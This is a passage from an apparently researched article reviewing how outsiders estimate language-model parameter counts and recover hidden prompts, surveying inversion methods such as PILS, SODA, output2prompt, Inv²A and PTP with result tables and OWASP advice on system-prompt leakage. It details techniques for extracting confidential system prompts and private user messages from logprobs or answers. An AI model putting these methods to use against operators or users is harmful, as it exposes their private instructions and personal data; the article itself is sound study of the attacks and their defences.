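| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
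| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion–2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74–753 billion | Not tested |

The lower bounds are all below Li's estimates, so the two methods do not contradict each other on these models, but they rank the models differently by size. Before halving, Nikolić's estimates were 122 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 866 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, while Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is the larger of the two.

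The lower bounds are too loose to support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI has stopped making its models bigger. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, but so does Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-pro, which has a trillion. Several Claude and Gemini models also share a bound of 405 billion, partly because no larger dense model was available for comparison.

Refusals are a serious problem for Li's method because it scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. With reasoning off, the estimates for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, also scored lower in version 4.5 than in 3.5, while Nikolić's bound on its size rose from 35 to 49 billion.

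Reasoning can change the size estimate just as much. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, enough to multiply the estimate by about 12 with the same number of weights. Nikolić avoids this by testing only models that can answer without reasoning, which excludes Google's Gemini Pro models.

Training data affects both methods. Nikolić assumes that all developers' training data contains the popular texts about equally often. As evidence, the paper shows that models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easiest to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. However, if one developer trained on all the popular texts twice as often as another, its model could complete them more accurately without any change in the ranking. A model specialised in programming, or one whose developer had removed memorised books, would look smaller than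 it is.

For factual questions, Li has better evidence that differences in training matter little on average. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* confirmed this for the first version of the data. A commenter on the post warned that developers may put less effort into teaching models obscure facts in future, which would make new models look smaller than they are.

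Another commenter asked whether distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, could make the small model look larger than it is. One reply was that a distilled model can't store more facts than its parameters allow. But most models probably store less than the maximum, so distillation could still raise a model's score above what is normal for its size. The discussion did not include a test of this.

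The methods also measure different things in mixture-of-experts models. Li found that total parameters predicted a model's score better than the number used per token, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. According to the blog post, this gap is partly an artefact of the models having fairly similar per-token counts. The typical prediction errors were much closer, at factors of 1.49 and 1.69. Still, Li's estimates are best read as total size, whereas NightVision's default formula can give a figure closer to the number of parameters used per token.

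### What a parameter count would tell a regulator

Knowing a model's size would help researchers explain its performance. If one company's model beats another's, the reason could be better training or more parameters. Size also affects how much memory and computing power the model needs, and therefore whether its price is plausible.

Regulators often care more about the amount of computation used in training than about a model's size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This number is commonly estimated as six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens, but none of these methods reveals how many tokens a developer used. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula needs the number of parameters used per token. Using the total for Qwen3-30B-A3B would overstate the computation ninefold. Li's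 90% interval also covers a tenfold range, so the estimate could show whether a model is above or below the legal threshold only if the model is far from that threshold.

Size is a poor measure of what a model can do, and therefore of how dangerous it might be. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, rose by about two percentage points a month among open models of the same size. A regulator who relied on size could miss a small recent model that is more capable than a large older one.

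A regulator with the legal power to demand a parameter count may still want to check the developer's answer. The text-only methods could cast doubt on a claim that was too low by a factor of ten, but could not reliably detect one that was too low by a factor of two.

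## Recovering prompts from next-token probabilities

Logprobs can reveal a model's prompt as well as its width. This matters when the person who sees the logprobs did not write the prompt. For example, a company may put confidential instructions before a customer's question, or a developer may save a model's logprobs but delete the private messages that produced them.

SipIt doesn't work here because it needs a hidden state for every position in the prompt, and next-token probabilities give information only about the states from the last position onwards. Researchers have instead trained inverters on millions of prompts paired with the resulting probabilities. These inverters worked well on some open-weight models from 2023, but few commercial APIs now return the data they need.

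### Why one prediction contains traces of the whole prompt

A model can continue "The ferry leaves at" mainly by predicting that a time comes next. Replacing "ferry" with "boat" should hardly change the probability of "noon", so we might expect the prediction to contain almost no information about which word was in the prompt.

Morris and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia. GPT-4 replaced one word near the start of each paragraph with a close synonym. The researchers then compared Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities for the two versions, at various distances after the replaced word.

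They used two measures. The first, KL divergence, weights each token by its probability:

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after the swap. If the swap raises a token's probability from one in a million to two in a million, its logprob rises by 0.69, a large change, but the token's term in the sum is smaller than a millionth. The second measure, Hamming distance, is the number of digits that differ when each probability is written as 16 binary digits, so a rare token counts as much as a common one.

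Further from the replaced word, the KL divergence fell towards zero but the Hamming distance did not. The likely tokens soon had nearly the same probabilities in both versions, while the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

This shows that an early word leaves a trace, but not that anyone can identify the word from it. Hamming distance also counts a change in the last binary digit as much as a change in the first, so it can make tiny differences look important.

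These traces tend to survive because each layer adds to the vectors from the layer below instead of replacing them. The final hidden state also has plenty of room for them. In Llama 2 7B, it has 4,096 entries, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, while a 25-token prompt takes only about 375 bits to specify. The output matrix then mixes the state's entries into every token's logit.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found similar leaks from images. They asked three models that accept both images and text whether a photograph contained a certain object, and told them to reply in one word. They then trained simple classifiers on the logits for that word to detect whether the photograph also contained a person, which the question had not mentioned.

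With the logits of a few hundred tokens, the classifiers were right 90 to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the models' hidden states did only slightly better, at 93 to 94%. The logits for "yes" and "no" alone were useless for this task, and the top 20 logits gave 58 to 62% accuracy.

### The 2023 inverter

Morris and colleagues built their inverter from T5, a language model with one part that processes the input text and another that generates the output. T5 normally takes a sequence of vectors, one for each token, but Llama 2 outputs a single list of 32,000 logprobs.

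They cut the list into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, padding the last piece with zeros. A small neural network converts each piece into a vector, and T5 processes the 42 vectors as if they were a 42-token sentence, then writes out its guess at the prompt. The pieces have no meaning as words, since each one covers 768 consecutive tokens in the vocabulary, but T5 can learn during training how they relate to prompts.

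The researchers collected 2.33 million instructions and questions from public datasets. They ran Llama 2 on each one, recorded the probabilities for the first token of the answer, and trained T5 to reproduce the prompt from those probabilities. The training requires no access to the target model's weights, but it needs complete lists of probabilities for millions of prompts.

The inverter exactly recovered 27% of test prompts from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. Token F1 averaged 78 and 76, respectively, so the inverter recovered most of the words even when it did not recover the whole prompt. The abstract of the conference version by Morris and colleagues gives 23% for "LLAMA-7B", which seems to be the chat figure. The 23% comes from an inverter adapted to the chat model; the standard version recovered 17%, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing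 Next-Token Distributions*.

These test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. About 78% of that collection comes from LaMini, whose prompts average 21 words. The inverter did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. It exactly recovered 10.5% of a set of programming requests when inverting the base model and 8.2% when inverting the chat model. For both models, it recovered between 6 and 7% of the helpful-harmless set, which Anthropic collected for training assistants and which contains many toxic requests. Its guesses for that set averaged 39.5 tokens, more than twice the length of the real prompts, perhaps because it had learned the typical length of its training prompts.

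Many of the failed reconstructions kept the form of the question but changed the details. One prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The reconstruction replaced Steinbeck with J.D. Salinger, the book with *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Nobel with the Pulitzer.

The researchers also tested prompts containing personal details. The inverter recovered 76 to 87% of countries, but only 3 to 6% of first names and 1 to 2% of last names. Vec2Text, in contrast, recovered 89% of full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. One likely reason is that an embedding has to represent the whole text, whereas a prediction mainly has to represent what comes next. The country largely determines the answer to "List the countries that border Iran", but a name often makes no difference to the answer. For example, when a prompt asked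 whether a man called Andrejs Kisins likes dogs, the inverter returned "André" for the name.

Morris and colleagues also tried correcting the guesses as Vec2Text does, running each one through Llama 2 and training a second model to improve it. This didn't help, and the BLEU score fell from 58.7 after one correction to 56.4 after five. They suggest that the corrector may have had too few nearly correct guesses to learn from, or that the space of probabilities is harder to search than the space of embeddings.

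### From logprobs to the hidden state

The 2023 inverter used 32,000 numbers from a single prediction. That list is longer than it needs to be, because all of a model's logit vectors lie in a space with far fewer dimensions. *Better Language Model Inversion* presents PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), which compresses the list without losing information and uses the space saved to include more predictions.

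The compression takes a few lines of algebra. The logprob of token i is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Subtracting the logprob of one token from that of another cancels this term. If wᵢ is the row of the output matrix that belongs to token i, then

log pᵢ − log pₙ = zᵢ − zₙ = (wᵢ − wₙ) · h

The dot means that we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Each difference between logprobs is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state h, with the same weights for every prompt. If the model's hidden dimension is d, then d suitable differences contain all the information in h.

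The toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 shows how this works. Its output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and one prompt gave the logits (1, 2, 3, −1). The first two logits are 2 and 3 higher than the fourth. Subtracting the fourth row from the first two gives (0, 1) and (−1, 2), so

h₂ = 2 and −h₁ + 2h₂ = 3

The solution is h = (1, 2), the hidden state that produced these logits.

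Someone who doesn't know the output matrix can't write down these equations, but they still have the numbers 2 and 3. A prompt with the hidden state (3, 1) would give 1 and −1 instead. Each pair is the prompt's hidden state multiplied by the same unknown matrix, so an inverter can learn how the pairs relate to prompts without knowing h.

The choice of tokens matters. The first and third logits are 2 and 4 higher than the fourth, and in this model the third logit's lead is always twice the first's. Both differences depend only on h₂, so h₁ can't be recovered from them. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing slightly more than d tokens at random.

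To check the compression, a version of PILS was trained on a single prediction per prompt. It used about an eighth as many numbers as the 2023 inverter and exactly recovered 27.0% of prompts from the base model, compared with the inverter's 26.6%.

### Why later predictions help

PILS records a compressed vector at each step as the target model writes its answer. Its inverter, also based on T5, takes these vectors in order, as if each were a word. Training took about a week on four GPUs.

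Although a single hidden state in principle determines the prompt, some details are hard to extract until the model is about to use them. One prompt in the paper contained the words "felt" and "afraid". The inverter identified most of the prompt within a few steps but needed several more for these two words. It could recover "afraid" when the model wrote "fear", and "felt" at the word "have", which gives no obvious hint of it.

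Chat models also tend to restate the request. When asked for a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array, Llama 2 Chat began with a sentence that repeated almost the whole request. That sentence is about 18 tokens long, so an inverter that stops after 16 steps misses its last two words, "an array".

The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly. Familiar prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, and arrows mark inverters that received more steps in the test than in training.

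| Target and method | Familiar prompts | Code prompts | Helpful-harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 2023 logprob inverter | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, earlier text-only inverter | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS, 1 step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS, 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS, 16 → 32 steps | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS, 32 → 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
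| Llama 3 Instruct, PILS, 16 → 32 steps | 32.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

The largest gain is on code prompts, where going from 16 to 32 steps more than doubled the same inverter's success rate. This fits the explanation that the model restates the request, since a restated request often ends after the 16th token.

The abstract's claim of an increase from 17% to 60% is also about code prompts. The 17% is the result for the text-only inverter, which doesn't use logprobs. The 2023 logprob inverter reached only 8%.

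It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over the text-only method comes from the logprobs. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) lists the text-only inverter as trained on 30,000 prompts, while PILS was trained on about two million. The PILS experiments don't include a text-only inverter trained on as much data. Morris and colleagues did train one in 2023, and it recovered no prompts exactly. But the later text-only inverter did much better with less data, so the 2023 result may only reflect a weak design.

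### Base models, chat models and Llama 3

A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, often continues a text by repeating it. A plain request to repeat the prompt can therefore work better than an inverter. The best of 20 such requests recovered 61.5% of code prompts and 64.5% of helpful-harmless prompts from Llama 2's base version, while the inverter PILS recovered 48.1% and 35.4% with 32 steps. The researchers picked the best request after seeing the results, which inflates its scores, but the advantage is large.

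None of the 20 requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version. Developers train chat models not to repeat their prompts, and the inverters were useful mainly because they still worked on such a model.

The helpful-harmless prompts were the hardest to recover from chat models. With 32 steps, PILS recovered 35.4% of them from the base model and 9.9% from Llama 2 Chat. Chat models refuse many of these requests, and a refusal usually repeats little of what the user asked, which may explain part of the gap.

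Prompts to Llama 3 Instruct were even harder to recover. The researchers suspect this is because the model was trained more thoroughly in safety and instruction-following. But they also trained its inverter for only half as many passes through the data, and did not report a test with 64 steps. Compared with the Llama 2 Chat inverter that went from 16 to 32 steps, the best comparison available, Llama 3's recovery rates were about 28% lower on familiar prompts, 62% lower on code prompts and 48% lower on helpful-harmless prompts. Without an equally well-trained inverter, we can't tell how much of this gap is due to the model.

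### How many logprobs are enough?

Both inverters depend on much longer lists of logprobs than APIs normally return. In a smaller version of their experiment, Morris and colleagues trained inverters that received only the most likely tokens:

| Logprobs given to the inverter | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| Top 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| Top 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
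| Top 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| All 32,000 | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The 1,000 most likely tokens accounted for 98% of the probability on average, but using only these tokens cut the BLEU score by almost half. This agrees with the synonym experiment, where the unlikely tokens preserved the differences.

In another test, however, the researchers gave an inverter trained on the full list only part of it. The inverter worked better with the likely tokens than with the unlikely ones, and the least likely tokens were only slightly more useful than a random selection. Unlikely tokens seem to matter because there are so many of them, rather than because each one is especially informative.

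Recovering an input takes far fewer logits when the target model's weights are available. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, which uses gradients to search for an input that reproduces the observed output. Unlike a trained inverter, SODA can check each guess by running it through the model. The table shows the percentage of inputs, each one to three random tokens long, that SODA recovered exactly from a model with 33 million parameters.

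| Logits visible at each step | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 25 | 54.7 | 94.9 | 91.6 |
| All | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

Three tokens from this model's vocabulary take only about 47 bits to specify, so a few precise logits can be enough to identify them. The trained inverter was nearly useless when limited to 20 logprobs, but someone who has the model's weights could still use those logprobs to recover a very short prompt.

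Logits can also confirm a guessed input. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA at least the top two logits, every match it reported was the true input. When they gave it only the text of a single output token, 98% of its reported matches were other inputs that produced the same token.

SODA's success depends heavily on input length. With all the logits of one output token and a much longer search, it recovered 98.5% of five-token random inputs from the small model but 13.6% of ten-token ones. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered 42.4% at five tokens and none at nine or ten. Ordinary sentences were easier to recover, and with many restarts it recovered some up to 17 tokens long. From synthetic user messages of 15 to 24 tokens, it recovered no complete message and only 139 of about 20,000 tokens of personal information.

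Skapars and colleagues also trained an inverter, similar to the one from 2023, on random tokens. It recovered 3.9% of inputs one to ten tokens long, while SODA recovered 79.5%. Trained inverters depend on language being predictable, so they should do worst on passwords, account numbers and other strings that follow no pattern.

### One inverter per model

An attacker who can't collect millions of outputs from the target could try an inverter trained on another model. Morris and colleagues tested their inverter for Llama 2 7B Chat on larger versions of the same model. Its token F1 on familiar prompts fell from 76 to 44 on the 13B version and 43 on the 70B version. Both scores are well above the 17 that an inverter with almost no information reached in their smaller experiment.

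The PILS inverter is trained on one model's outputs and can't directly use those of a model with a different vocabulary, because each position in its input stands for a particular token. PILS gets around this by finding the hidden state in the first model that best reproduces the second model's logprobs for the tokens they share. The inverter then receives the output that the first model would produce from that hidden state. Llama 2 shares about 24,000 tokens with Mistral and 13,000 with GPT-4o, which is enough to fit the 4,096 unknown values in its hidden state.

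PILS did poorly on prompts sent to Mistral 7B Instruct, with a token F1 of 38 for familiar prompts, 43 for code and 19 for the helpful-harmless set. The text-only inverter scored 61, 70 and 36. The researchers suggest that PILS learns details of its target's probabilities that don't carry over to other models, while an inverter trained on text can learn only general patterns. An outsider who can't query a model extensively would therefore do better with its answers than with its logprobs.

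A target model's size seems to matter less than its family. Morris and colleagues trained separate inverters for GPT-2 models with between 117 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and their BLEU scores differed by only about one point. But only one of these experiments used a target anywhere near the size of today's leading models, and it tested an already trained inverter on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

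The prompts were also short. The training datasets averaged 7 to 32 words per prompt, and the 2023 inverter had a limit of 64 tokens. Operators' hidden instructions can be far longer, and PILS recovered much less of them than of ordinary user prompts.

### Who can still get the data

PILS needs a little over 4,096 logprobs per step for a model the size of Llama 2 7B. That is far fewer than the whole vocabulary, but about 200 times the 20 that OpenAI's API returns. The researchers tested it on open-weight models, where they could read every logprob. For commercial models, they assumed an attacker would reconstruct the logprobs with logit bias, which providers have since restricted.

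Some of OpenAI's and Google's newest models return no logprobs. Claude doesn't return them either when customers use it with software written for OpenAI's API; Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the logprobs field as always empty.

Returning only text and always choosing the most likely token does not fully protect a prompt. SODA recovered about 17% of its shortest inputs from text generated this way, although it needed the model's weights. Morris and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that this was the only foolproof protection, because repeated random samples would gradually reveal the probabilities.

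Providers could also change how the model samples. Morris and colleagues found that the inverter did worse when they removed unlikely tokens or changed the temperature, the number that divides every logit before the softmax. Both changes also affect the text that users get. Removing tokens deletes information, but temperature only scales the gaps between logprobs, so changing it is weak protection if the attacker knows the setting and can see the logprobs.

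Services built on open-weight models are probably the main remaining exposure. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that vLLM, a popular program for running such models, can return any number of logits. An operator who lets customers use this option, or passes on stored logprobs as if they were harmless, could provide everything PILS needs. Skapars and colleagues recommend that agreements about user data explicitly cover the storage and transfer of logits.

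## Recovering prompts from plain answers, and the secrecy of system prompts

Even when a provider returns no logprobs, the answer contains clues to the prompt. Models tend to repeat parts of a request, stay on its topic and follow the requested format. Since 2024, researchers have trained inverters that use only these clues. These inverters often recover the substance of a prompt, but much less often its exact words.

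This difference matters most for system prompts, the instructions an operator places before the user's text. A prompt with the same effect may be enough for someone who wants to copy an app, but checking whether a chatbot follows rules that work against its users requires the rules themselves, which published reconstructions of real system prompts tend to leave out.

### Why many prompts fit one answer

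Suppose a chatbot writes "The ferry leaves at noon." The user may have asked "When does the ferry leave?" or "When does the boat leave?", and nobody can be sure from the answer alone. Bayes' rule describes how far an answer narrows down the possibilities:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The probability of a prompt x given an answer y is proportional to how likely the model is to answer x with y, multiplied by how common x is. If people ask two questions equally often, and the model writes "ferry" in 90% of its answers to the first and 30% of its answers to the second, an answer containing "ferry" is three times as likely to have come from the first question. A second answer with the same word, generated independently from the same prompt, raises the ratio to nine to one, and a third raises it to 27 to one.

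Extra answers help much less when two prompts have almost the same effect. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". The model's probabilities for the two prompts probably differ slightly, since different prompts almost always give different hidden states. But most of that difference would be in answers so rare that an outsider would need an enormous number of samples to notice it.

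### Output2prompt

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, which recovers prompts from text outputs alone and was later compared with PILS. The table compares output2prompt with two newer methods, Inv²A (Ye and colleagues) and PTP (Suhail and colleagues).

| Method | What it observes | Target's weights | Main test | Exact match | Token F1 |
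|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 64 answers | Not needed | 1,000 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| Inv²A | 1 answer | Needed | 4,000 prompts to a specially trained Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.4% | 65.9 |
| PTP | 1 answer | Not needed | 100 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B | Unclear | Unclear |

An example in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows why output2prompt uses so many answers. Llama is asked which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is a nonrenewable resource. One of its answers begins "Of the options given", which reveals that the prompt contained a list. In another, Llama calls coal option (D), although the list had three unlettered entries. An inverter given only that answer might wrongly add a fourth option, but one given many answers can learn to rely on what they have in common.

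Output2prompt is based on T5, like the logprob inverters. T5 normally compares every input token with every other, which would take about 17 million comparisons per layer for 64 answers of 64 tokens each. Output2prompt processes each answer separately and combines the results only when it writes the prompt, which cuts the number to about 262,000. It is somewhat less accurate than a version that made all the comparisons, which recovered 25.0% of prompts exactly.

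Zhang and colleagues trained the inverter on 30,000 prompts in four hours on one GPU, and say it needs far less data than the 2023 logprob inverter. But each prompt came with 64 answers, so the target model had to write about 1.9 million answers. The reduction is mostly in the number of prompts the attacker has to find.

The paper's claim to outperform the logprob inverter also depends on the metric. On Llama 2 Chat, output2prompt had the higher cosine similarity, 96.7 against 93.5 on a 100-point scale, but the logprob inverter recovered more prompts exactly (26.6% in this comparison). On the base version of Llama 2, output2prompt did better on both measures and recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly.

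Going from 64 answers to 256 raised the BLEU score by less than one point; variety among the answers mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues made the target's sampling less random, BLEU fell from 56.9 to 45.0, presumably because the answers repeated each other.

Without retraining, the inverter recovered 6% to 9% of prompts exactly from the answers of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. On two collections of prompts unlike its training data, it recovered almost none exactly. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each original prompt and its reconstruction were likely to produce similar outputs. They report a success rate above 75% on new datasets by this measure, but the rates on these two collections were 44% and 63% before they trained the inverter on examples from each. That training raised one rate to 81% and lowered the other to 40%.

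### Using the target model as its own inverter

Ye and colleagues start from the idea that a model that turns prompts into answers already contains much of what it needs to do the reverse. Simply feeding it an answer doesn't work, though. When they tried this with GPT-2, the BLEU score was under 5.

Inv²A therefore adds a trained encoder, which converts an answer into vectors that the target model can take as input. The target model, with its weights unchanged, then writes out the prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different answers to the same prompt, by minimising

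L = −log [exp(s⁺) / Σ exp(s)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between two answers to the same prompt, and the sum also includes similarities to answers from other prompts. The full formula divides each similarity by a constant. If s⁺ is 2 and the other similarities are 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.665 and the loss is 0.41. If s⁺ rises to 4, the loss falls to 0.07. A second stage then trains the encoder to produce vectors from which the target model writes the correct prompt.

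Given one answer per prompt, Inv²A recovered an average of 10.4% of prompts exactly across eight datasets, while output2prompt recovered 4.0%. Output2prompt's BLEU score was 83 on a set of mathematics questions but between 18 and 35 on the other seven datasets. The examples that appear to come from the mathematics set begin with the same sentence, which an inverter could learn to write every time.

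The test also favoured the attacker. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers first trained the target model on 50,000 examples from each dataset so that its answers would follow the prompts more closely. When they applied the encoder to other models, apparently without first training those models this way, it recovered 6.8% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 13B, 1.7% from Llama 3 8B and 0.9% from Qwen2-7B.

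Some failed reconstructions are close to the original prompt but change the task. One prompt was a request for a database query to find names that start with the letter A, and its reconstruction was a request for names that contain an A.

The evidence for the paper's central idea is weak. When Ye and colleagues used Qwen2 instead of the target model to write out the prompt, the exact match rate fell only from 6.65% to 6.55%, and BLEU fell by less than two points. The loss should have been much larger if the target's own internal representation were essential. The result also suggests that keeping a model's weights secret may protect prompts less than the method's requirements imply.

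Ye and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be the last participant in a system like Petals, where different machines run different layers. But this participant also receives hidden states, from which SipIt recovered every test prompt. Recovering prompts from text alone is a more serious concern when someone publishes or forwards an answer without its prompt.

Making sampling more random does little to protect prompts. Inv²A recovered 6.9% of prompts exactly at the least random setting and still recovered 4.6% at the most random one. Ye and colleagues also tried adding noise inside the target model, which protected prompts better but made the model's answers worse.

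### Predicting the previous token

PTP, which Suhail and colleagues published in July 2026, predicts each token from the ones after it instead of the ones before it:

p(yₜ₋₁ | yₜ, yₜ₊₁, …)

The researchers reverse the order of the tokens, so that "The ferry leaves at noon" becomes "noon at leaves ferry The", and train a new language model on the reversed text in the usual way. Given a reversed answer, this model generates a prompt, also in reverse.

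Most of the training text comes from the target model, which writes a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary. For Qwen3-0.6B, these passages total about 38 million tokens per round of training, and the researchers generate new ones for every round. They then train the inverter briefly on 400 real prompts paired with the target's answers. PTP doesn't need the target's weights, but it does need the target's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) to recover a prompt's exact tokens.

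PTP can produce several guesses for one answer. For an answer about finding out competitors' pricing strategies, the paper lists seven reconstructed prompts. One matches the original word for word, another is about what tactics a company could use, and a third is about the strengths and weaknesses of the competitors' strategies. An attacker would not know which of the seven was right. They could run each through the target model and discard those that produced answers very different from the original, but several might remain.

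The paper's main results are hard to interpret because they seem inconsistent. For the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, it reports an exact match score of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6. A prompt recovered exactly has an F1 of 100, so if 64.8% of the prompts were exact matches, the average F1 would be at least 64.8. The researchers may have compared the tokens position by position, in which case one extra word near the start would make everything after it count as wrong.

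That would also explain a strange result for output2prompt in the same test. Its token F1 was only 21, but its ROUGE-L score, which tolerates extra words, was 70. PTP's ROUGE-L was slightly lower, at 67, although the paper says PTP wins on every measure of token overlap. PTP's BLEU score was much higher (63 against 41), so it probably reproduces more of the original phrases. The paper gives no usable figure for how many prompts PTP recovered completely.

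The target also had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the prompts were about 25 to 30 tokens long. When the researchers used a Qwen-based inverter on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, ROUGE-L fell to 33. They attribute the drop mainly to differences in vocabulary and design between the two models. They did not test PTP on system prompts.

### How much of a system prompt comes back

A system prompt produces no answer by itself, so an outsider has to ask a question. Zhang and colleagues asked ordinary questions about what each assistant was for and how people might use it, and collected 64 short answers.

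They found no large public collection of real system prompts to train on, so they had GPT-3.5 write a prompt of roughly 200 tokens for each of about 26,000 apps in the GPT Store, using the app's name and description. The GPT Store is OpenAI's marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. They also tested the inverter on 29 real GPT Store prompts and on 103 prompts, taken from a public collection, that tell a chatbot to play a certain role.

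*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* also tested PILS on real GPT Store prompts and role prompts, using logprobs instead of plain text. Ye and colleagues used the synthetic prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The table's last column gives token F1 after further training on 50 prompts of the same kind.

| Inverter and target | System prompts | BLEU | Token F1 | F1 after further training |
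|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt, GPT-3.5 | Synthetic | 36.8 | 73.8 | Not tested |
| Inv²A, Llama 2 Chat | Synthetic | 24.3 | 53.3 | Not tested |
| output2prompt, GPT-3.5 | Real GPT Store | 6.4 | 37.6 | 36.3 |
| PILS, Llama 2 Chat | Real GPT Store | 10.8 | 34.1 | 43.7 |
| output2prompt, GPT-3.5 | Roles | 2.1 | 28.8 | 47.9 |
| PILS, Llama 2 Chat | Roles | 7.7 | 38.3 | 50.7 |

Only Ye and colleagues report exact matches for system prompts. In their test, Inv²A recovered two of 500 prompts exactly (0.4%), and output2prompt recovered none.

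The synthetic prompts were easier to recover than real ones for several reasons. GPT-3.5 had written all of them to the same pattern, and the inverters had trained on thousands of others like them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 was also the target. Much of what the inverters recovered may already have been public, because the prompts were based on the apps' published names and descriptions. Neither paper tests how well someone could guess a system prompt from the app's store page alone.

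*Better Language Model Inversion* attributes the low scores on real prompts to training that discourages chat models from revealing their instructions. PILS's unfamiliarity with system prompts must also contribute, since it had trained on ordinary user prompts and 50 examples of system prompts were enough to raise its F1 by 10 to 12 points. Long prompts are also hard to recover in full. On synthetic prompts averaging 433 tokens, output2prompt's reconstructions averaged 204, so at least half of the text was missing, although their cosine similarity to the originals was still 97 out of 100.

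GPT-4o judged that output2prompt's reconstructions would probably produce similar outputs to the originals for 99% of the synthetic prompts and 19 of the 29 real ones. This is the main evidence that the inverter recovers a prompt's effect, but GPT-4o only read each pair of prompts, and nobody ran both and compared the answers. The judgements are also inconsistent with the other scores. Further training on role prompts raised the token F1 from 29 to 48, but the share of reconstructions that GPT-4o approved fell from 77% to 55%.

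One of the real prompts was for the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The reconstructions got its name and many of its tasks right, such as explaining code and generating unit tests. But they omitted the instructions to keep answers short and impersonal, to turn away questions unrelated to software, and to plan each program in pseudocode first. They also added a claim about the assistant's training data that was not in the original.

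Another real prompt, for a web development assistant, included a rule that the model must never say it didn't know something. The reconstructions listed the right programming languages but left this rule out. The researchers asked about what each assistant does, which may be why the answers revealed its purpose better than its rules.

Some instructions leave no trace in ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that tells a model to act as a technology forecaster if the user types a certain keyword, and as a historian otherwise. Someone who doesn't know the keyword would see only the historian's answers, and the inverter would recover only the historian instruction.

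Users can also talk some deployed models into repeating their instructions, so an outsider may not need an inverter at all.

### Designing for a prompt that leaks

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises operators not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It says the main danger comes from what the operator has put in the prompt or relies on it to do, rather than from the disclosure itself. For example, a password in a system prompt gives anyone who reads it access to another system, so the guidance recommends keeping passwords and similar data where the model can't reach them.

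OWASP also describes a bank chatbot whose system prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who gets the chatbot to ignore it can spend more, but if the bank's payment software enforces the limit, learning the number gains the customer very little. For this reason, OWASP recommends that ordinary software check what each user may do, and that a separate system check the model's output.

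OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a chatbot's restrictions just by using it. A person can do this even though the inverters failed to recover rules, because a person can ask better questions than those on a fixed list. For example, anyone who asks a programming assistant about cooking will soon find out that it answers only questions about software.

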